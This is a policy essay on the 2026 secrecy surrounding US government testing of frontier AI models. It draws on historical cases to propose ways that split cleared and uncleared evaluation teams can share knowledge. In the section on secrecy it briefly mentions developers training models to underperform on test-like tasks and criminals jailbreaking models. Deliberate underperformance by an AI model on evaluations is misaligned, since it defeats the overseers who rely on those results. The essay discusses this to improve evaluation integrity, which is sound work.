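About a week after Trump signed the order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the US testing centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The centre kept testing models internally. The White House also had it take down its announcement of the May testing agreements.

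The instruction caused a dispute inside the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model testing. Other officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power, while David Sacks and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the industry down. The account relies on unnamed sources, but later events are consistent with it.

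The White House finished the voluntary framework by early August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the White House discussed the framework on August 4 with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and had no plan to publish the details. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the testing standards are classified and that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting.

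CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor a company has to release a review's result or even say that the review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". When a company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the review, fell below the threshold or received a designation. The framework seems to have remained confidential up to December 2026.

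The halt on publishing wasn't complete. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a few days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model. The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, while the best US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

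This assessment comes close to the public version of a layered report. It states plainly that Kimi K3 is well behind the best models, describes the tasks, and discloses that its overall estimate comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. It also notes that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It doesn't mention any dissent or outside check, although two governments did the work together. It also doesn't name the leading US models in the comparison. The omission would fit a rule against publishing findings about American models, but the assessment doesn't state one.

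The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In late September Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The assessments did not resume after the centre was renamed. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent head and that Congress had been asking since August why the centre's reports had stopped.

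On November 24 the centre did release a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. The guide explains how to measure the extra help people get from a model, so it may be useful to other evaluators, but it isn't a finding about any particular model. The officials had presented the June halt as lasting only while the government carried out the order. Four months after the order's deadline for the framework, they don't appear to have lifted the halt.

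A change could come from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Trump announced in October under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to make recommendations.

### How much secrecy the tests need

The administration treats these tests as a matter of national security, and there is a reasonable case for keeping parts of them secret. Criminals would learn from a detailed result which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking, and for which kind of attack. A developer could aim to stay just under a published threshold, perhaps by training the model to do badly on tasks that resemble the test. The Congressional Research Service also notes that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract attackers, which is a reason to keep few copies.

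The public had no right to see results before the order, either. The government's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for publishing tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. The centre had published assessments because its status as a civilian agency allowed it to.

These arguments justify hiding the tasks, the threshold and the detailed results, but not which companies took part or how a review works. According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the participating companies may see the framework. If the worry is that developers will game the process, it is odd to show its rules only to developers. The classified benchmark may, however, contain much that the framework doesn't.

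Critics also expect mistakes. The NSA helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch an error. This slightly overstates the NSA's control, since two other departments share in designing the benchmark. However, the order doesn't let the officials whom the NSA director consults overrule him.

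The general worry that secrecy lets errors go unnoticed is sound. CORE-Bench's maintainers found out how far they had underrated a model when an outside researcher ran the test himself, which he couldn't have done if the benchmark had been classified.

A columnist at Semafor notes that governments don't approve drugs or test car safety in secret. He also thinks critics may be imagining too much, because the government has little worth hiding so far. The comparison with cars is imperfect, because a detailed account of a successful hack can help the next attacker, while crash-test results don't help anyone cause a crash.

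An agency could at least prove that it hadn't moved a secret threshold to suit a particular company. Before testing, it would write the threshold in a document and publish the document's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one digit of the document would produce a different code, so a cleared outsider could later check that the agency had used the original document. The document would also need some random text, because otherwise anyone could calculate the code for every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which matched. The hash wouldn't show that the threshold was sensible.

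### Federally funded centres as outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation standards. Contractors such as universities and nonprofits run these centres, mainly for one government sponsor. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The candidates already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity.

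The government would still make the final decision. The proposal compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before an agency authorises it. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive early access, since the order gives none.

A strength of the plan is the centres' independence from AI companies. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

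Independence from the government is more doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) says the centres can offer objective advice but are also "dependent on federal support" and have a long-term relationship with the agency that pays them. The NSA sponsors one of the four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre could find arithmetic errors, but it would be in an awkward position if it thought the NSA director had reached the wrong verdict. The Pentagon should choose a centre with a different sponsor and protect its contract for several years, since a sponsor can end an adviser's funding, as the Pentagon did with JASON.

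Another assessor would take time and money, a drawback acknowledged in the proposal. The centre would have at most 30 days, too little time to repeat everything after the agency finished, but it could regrade a random sample of answers while the tests were still running. If the agency's graders were wrong on 5 per cent of answers, a sample of 50 would have about a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. If they were wrong on 2 per cent, the chance would be about 64 per cent. Regrading wouldn't reveal weak elicitation, so the assessor should also run some of the tasks with its own prompts.

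An outside assessment informs the public only if the agency also publishes who the assessor was, how much it checked and whether it agreed. With that addition, the proposal looks like the most practical way to get a real check on the NSA's work soon, because the people and buildings already exist. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, another plan from the Federation of American Scientists, would create a new centre under the Commerce Department. That would make the assessor more independent of the NSA, but the government would have to build the centre first.

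### Classified studies with a public version

The National Academies, private nonprofit bodies that advise the US government on science, have long experience of reporting on secret evidence. By law they must publish the final report of a study done for a federal agency. If that report would disclose protected material, such as classified information, they must instead publish an abbreviated version without it. They also name the committee members and, after publication, the main outside reviewers, so readers who can't see the evidence can at least judge the people who did.

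In 2004 a National Academies committee gave Congress a classified report on whether terrorists could attack the pools where US power plants keep spent nuclear fuel. A public version followed in 2005, after months of argument with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over what it could contain. It kept the findings and recommendations, some slightly reworded, and left out details that would help an attacker. The commission publicly disputed some of the recommendations.

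A study of terrorism and the electricity grid went much worse. The Academies finished it in 2007, but the Department of Homeland Security, which had sponsored it, classified the entire report, even though the committee believed it contained nothing secret. The public couldn't read it until 2012.

Even the quicker of these cases took most of a year, and by then an AI developer would probably have replaced the model. The Academies also negotiated over long texts after writing them. It would help if the agency and the release official agreed on a template before testing, as it does with summaries for colleagues. They should also set a deadline for the official's answer and agree on who decides if the official misses it. Classified text can't be released by default at that point, but the question can go straight to someone more senior.

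### The bird flu papers

Another option is to publish a redacted version and give the full text to selected people outside the government. In 2011 and 2012, scientists and officials tried and failed to arrange this for two papers on H5N1 bird flu.

Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to consider leaving them out if the government found a way to give them to scientists who needed them, for example to watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds.

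Nobody could set up such a system in time. Someone would have had to decide which flu researchers and health officials should be allowed to read the papers, in many countries, including those where the virus was spreading. Someone would also have had to hold the papers and answer for leaks. With so many readers, the details would probably have leaked before long, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

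Under export law, a paper that goes only to approved readers may lose the exemption for published research, so the redaction could also have created a need for licences. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*.

In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that redacting these papers wasn't workable, because national and international laws made it too difficult to create a system of selective access quickly. They favoured publishing both in full after a delay. In March the US board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months. Outsiders could see from the published vote that the experts were much less comfortable with one paper than with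 the other, without learning anything about how to make the virus.

In an AI assessment, unlike the bird flu case, security clearances already settle which Americans may read the full record. They don't cover a foreign evaluator who needs to compare results, or an uncleared specialist who could spot a mistake. Before the model arrives, the agency would need to choose those readers, obtain any licences and agree on what each may see. In the bird flu case, this work began after the papers were written, when each week of delay kept the findings from people trying to prevent a pandemic.

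## Keeping knowledge moving between the two sides

A public report comes out once, at the end of an assessment, but team members have to learn from one another throughout, even though some are not allowed to see what others are working on.

Cleared experts have judgement that the builders need. A virologist who has graded 200 controlled answers knows what a nearly right answer looks like and where models tend to go wrong, and the builders would write better proxy tasks if they knew this. Release review slows the sharing of this knowledge and blocks some of it.

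Builders, in turn, have technical knowledge that the cleared staff need. A builder may tell an operator anything he knows about the harness except a developer's secrets, but he can't see what she is struggling with. He might know that a certain warning is harmless, or that the model stops early unless the prompt includes the time remaining, and never mention it because nobody asked.

Lessons also have to pass from one assessment to the next. The notes stay on the controlled side and the borrowed reviewers leave, so new builders may inherit last year's code without knowing what went wrong with it. Rotating reviewers carry some lessons over, but only for as long as they stay.

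### Why know-how suffers most

All three flows include tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't easily write down. A split team loses more of this than of anything else, because an official can't approve in advance what a builder will learn by watching a specialist grade for an afternoon, the way they could approve a document.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the problem in past biological weapons programmes for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), partly by interviewing people who had worked in them. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews her argument. She distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. People can explain the first kind, but only after direct contact has shown them that it matters. The second kind is too complex or unconscious to explain, and others acquire it only by working for a long time with someone who has it.

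Some knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's excerpts from the book, calls this communal knowledge. It adds that scientists often change a procedure as they go without recording the change, because they are short of time or don't realise that it matters. A cleared engineer might likewise let the model retry a failed step and not write that down. The next team would then get a lower score and not know why.

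Both the Soviet and the American programmes suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams. Secrecy seems to have made these problems worse in the Soviet programme. According to Eden and colleagues, secrecy, rigid planning, shortages and political interference led staff there to focus on following the "correct" procedure, and even to fake results.

This history doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The American programme did poorly largely because of weak coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority, and the Soviet one still produced agents in large quantities. But the same retreat into procedure is a plausible danger for a split team, because an operator who doesn't know why a step exists may keep following it after it has stopped making sense.

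### Groups whose members hold different facts

People often don't share what they know, even when they are free to. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s with an experiment called the hidden profile.

Suppose three people have to choose between two job candidates. Anna has six strengths and Ben has four. Each person gets a sheet that lists all of Ben's strengths but only two of Anna's, a different two for each person. Everyone therefore starts out preferring Ben, although Anna has more strengths. The group will find this out only if people mention the facts that only they have. For comparison, other groups get all ten facts on every sheet.

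In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of these studies in a meta-analysis. Groups whose facts were split among members were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. The groups with split facts tended to discuss what every member knew, and groups that brought out more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

That figure probably overstates the problem for most split teams. The experimenters arranged the facts so that the shared ones pointed to the wrong answer, while in a real assessment the secret facts will often confirm what the team already thought. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a course text, also warns that laboratory groups usually get more information than they would in real life, so the results may not generalise.

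In another respect, the experiments understate how hard it is to share knowledge between cleared and uncleared staff. Participants could share anything, so the studies measure how much people neglect to share, but not the effect of a legal ban on sharing.

The ban mostly applies in one direction, though. Cleared reviewers may hear everything uncleared builders know, so the team's cleared members can still have all the facts. When a score looks surprisingly low, the builders should send over every explanation they can think of, including the dull ones, and someone who can read the transcripts should choose between them. If the builders diagnose the score themselves, they will be working from incomplete information.

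Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that a group has to discuss and think through its information intensively and without bias. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which groups that used a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the decisive facts are harder to uncover, and in a split team they can be very hard to uncover.

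### Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, tried both sharing information openly and restricting it. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, let the scientists designing the bombs discuss the whole problem with one another. Workers at Oak Ridge, who separated the uranium, learned very little about what their work was for.

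Many years later, in *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how this affected Oak Ridge. Los Alamos had sent instructions for measuring how much of the explosive kind of uranium a sample contained, but Oak Ridge never got the measurement right. Emilio Segrè, another physicist, insisted on going to look, over the Army's objections. At the plant he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution, and they told him they would handle purified uranium the same way. That could have started a deadly chain reaction, because the water in the solution slows neutrons, so much less uranium is needed.

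The Army thought the plant was safe because it had calculated that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. Nobody at Oak Ridge knew the danger existed, so nobody asked about it, and Los Alamos hadn't warned them because none of its staff had seen the plant. A question-and-answer system wouldn't have helped, since neither side knew there was anything to ask about.

When Feynman went to explain the fix, an officer wanted him to give Oak Ridge only the safety rules and leave out the physics. Feynman refused, saying people can't follow such rules unless they understand them, and a colonel thought for five minutes and then let him explain the physics. The Oak Ridge engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

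Feynman's other story is about a group at Los Alamos that ran bomb calculations on punched-card machines. The Army had picked young men with engineering ability and told them nothing about the purpose of the work. In nine months they solved three problems. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what the work was for, they solved nine in three months, worked nights without supervision and invented better methods.

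That is a ninefold increase, but knowing the purpose can't explain all of it. Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who was neglecting the group to play with the machines. The group also started running two or three problems at once, which alone could double or triple the output, although the men may have managed this only because they now understood the job. In the same account, a colleague gives the later rate as nearly two problems a month, which would make the increase about sixfold.

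These are one man's memories, and both stories reflect well on him. The sites also differed in more than secrecy, since Oak Ridge was an industrial complex with tens of thousands of workers, most of whom didn't need bomb physics for their jobs. And Oak Ridge still produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb despite the compartments. The stories are better evidence about particular mistakes than about whether compartments slowed the whole project.

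Still, a split team can tell its builders what the assessment is for at almost no risk, because the purpose is seldom secret. If they know that a developer will use the score to decide on extra safeguards, they will see why a dropped answer matters.

### Doubts that fail to reach the reader

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim was false, and in 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction explained how the agencies had come to believe it.

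American intelligence agencies relied mainly on an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball for their claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence controlled access to him and didn't let American officers question him directly before the war. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated about 100 reports based on his statements without establishing whether he was reliable. Some CIA officers had serious doubts about him, but those doubts didn't reach Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the claim to the United Nations. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also declared another source on the laboratories a fabricator in May 2002, but his information appeared in a major intelligence estimate that October and in Powell's speech.

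Restricted access was only part of the cause. The commission also blamed analysts for believing a story that fitted their expectations. Several people with doubts were free to pass them on. This looks much like the hidden-profile experiments, in which people mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

A split team could easily repeat the mistake with the fabricator. If a cleared reviewer decides that an alarming transcript came from a broken tool, her correction may stay on the controlled side while the builders keep designing tasks around the original finding. Everyone who received the finding needs the correction, as with any summary that turns out to be wrong.

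### What patent secrecy did to later invention

The best data on what is lost when knowledge is kept secret comes from wartime patents. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep secret more than 11,000 patent applications on subjects from radar to synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders on November 30, 1945.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to measure the effect. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others of the same class and filing year, excluding Manhattan Project patents. Among firms without a government research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-up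 work. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then faded.

Firms with many secret patents were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and firms without a government contract.

The government's research contractors showed no detectable loss of citations. Gross notes that contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. Perhaps secrecy does less harm when the people who could build on an invention can get access to it, although contractors differed from other firms in many ways.

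The citation result matters more for a split team than the result about firms, because a secrecy order also took away a firm's patent rights and sales, which an evaluator doesn't stand to lose in the same way. Citations come closer to measuring the third flow, where people build on earlier work only if they know about it. They are an imperfect measure, partly because the patent office didn't print them until 1947.

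### The case for compartments

Secrecy also limited the spread of the inventions, as intended. Gross found that new technical terms from the secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war ended.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The laboratory's openness gave him more to pass on than narrower access would have, though he needed much of what he disclosed for his own job.

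*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, makes the modern argument for compartmentalizing the techniques and know-how that improve AI models. A developer can lock a model's weights on a few servers, but its techniques are spread over laptops, chat messages and people's memories, and a spy can learn a valuable one from a short conversation. Compartments limit how much any one thief or careless employee can give away. The same reasoning applies to a finding about weapons, which may also be short enough to remember.

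The report defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. It illustrates them with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training method depends on the data.

| Level | Attacker | How Dr Chen gets her answer | Cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | She opens the other team's files | Very little |
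| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Her manager asks, and the other team's leader sends a summary | Very little |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | The other team writes a sanitized summary and sends it through a monitored channel | Noticeable, with staff monitoring and no personal devices |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her | Heavy, with limits on travel, social media and remote work |
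| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Administrators pass on her request because she doesn't know who is on the other team; two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on removable media | Severe, with isolated buildings, no remote work and possibly living quarters on site |

Dr Chen gets an answer at every level, so compartments need not stop the flow of knowledge. But unlike the staff at Oak Ridge, she knew what to ask. At level 5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, so people are unlikely to notice connections by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that this rule particularly hampers AI research, which often requires combining ideas from several areas.

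The costs in the table are expert judgements, and nobody measured the loss of productivity. The study drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. Most participants were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research, so few of them were people whose work would slow down. The experts largely agreed that the higher levels are expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection is worth it.

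A split team can choose the rules for its own harness code, proxy tasks and fault reports, though not for its classified material. Level 2, where people share sensitive work with whoever needs it, is probably enough for most of what the team controls. Stricter rules would slow the part of the assessment that was supposed to move freely.

### Practices for a split team

Joint design sessions on open material are the best way to pass on tacit knowledge. The whole team works through a few public tasks in one room. A cleared specialist grades ten published answers aloud and explains each mark. The builders then repair a fault planted in the harness, while the operators watch and ask the builders why they looked where they did. The team can get through ten questions in an afternoon, whereas sending them one at a time through a two-day release review would take four working weeks.

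Before the discussion, each person should write down what they think nobody else in the room knows, since the hidden-profile studies suggest it may otherwise never come up. The specialist should explain her marks from published sources only, as with her other advice. The research on tacit knowledge and the experience of Oak Ridge both support these sessions, but nobody seems to have tested them in a split team. If the operators still send the builders questions the session was meant to answer, it was probably too much of a lecture.

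The cleared engineer who repairs the harness can also act as the team's liaison, because she already works with both sides. Like Segrè, she looks at the other side's work and notices what its staff didn't know to ask. She might spend an hour a week watching each side at its ordinary work, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. The evidence for liaisons is anecdotes like Feynman's and the finding that tacit knowledge moves with people. The usual failure is that everything comes to depend on the liaison, and work stops when she is on holiday. A second liaison would prevent this, if the agency will clear one.

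The record of approved answers that the team keeps for its summaries can also serve as a question log for the next team. Given the lesson of Oak Ridge, it should also list the builders' assumptions, such as "no answer is longer than 5,000 words" or "every task has one correct answer". A cleared reader can check the list in minutes and send any correction through release review. The team should keep questions about controlled material in a separate log on the high side. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with broad access could reveal restricted information to people who aren't entitled to it, so no assistant should be able to search both logs. There is no direct evidence that question logs improve evaluations, but they take little effort to keep. If the same question comes up in two assessments, that is a sign that staff aren't reading the log.

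The third flow needs scheduled downgrading, which means setting a date or event at which old findings lose some or all of their protection. Executive Order 13526 requires the official who first classifies information to set one. The date is normally no more than ten years ahead and at most 25, with exceptions that include key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Restricted Data has no automatic date. Ten years is far too long for lessons about AI models, but the official can also choose an event, such as the developer's withdrawal of the model. If the reviewers work from an existing classification guide, the date comes from the guide, so the team has to raise the date with the agency in advance.

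The wartime patents show why a schedule is better than case-by-case review. Four agencies had to agree before the patent office could lift an order, which took two to six months, and they tended to play it safe. Of 4,837 orders in one agency's records, only 311, or about 6 per cent, are listed as lifted individually. The general release at the end of the war made release the default. Agencies had 90 days to name the patents they wanted to keep secret, and fewer than 800 orders remained. Peace made that decision easier, but another agency had reviewed its 1,700 orders together in 1944, before the war ended, and nearly all of them were no longer in force by September 1945.

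Reviewers can make downgrading easier by keeping lessons about method in a separate file from the findings. A lesson such as "the harness cut off long answers" may be releasable within weeks, even if the answers themselves never are. If an official renews the restrictions on every one of a team's old findings when they come up for review, the review schedule has no practical effect.

Uncleared builders also need credit, because they can't list a classified result on a CV or even find out how their software did. The team can publish the harness and the proxy tasks under their names. It can also ask the release official to approve a short note after each run, such as one saying that the software completed 197 of 200 tasks. Feynman's punched-card group suggests that people work better when they know what their work is for, and the firms that lost the benefit of their secret patents moved to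 other fields. Both are loose analogies, so the case for credit rests mostly on common sense. Foreign intelligence services can use public credit to identify people to approach, and the RAND experts ranked approaches to people above every other kind of threat, so builders should be free to decline it.
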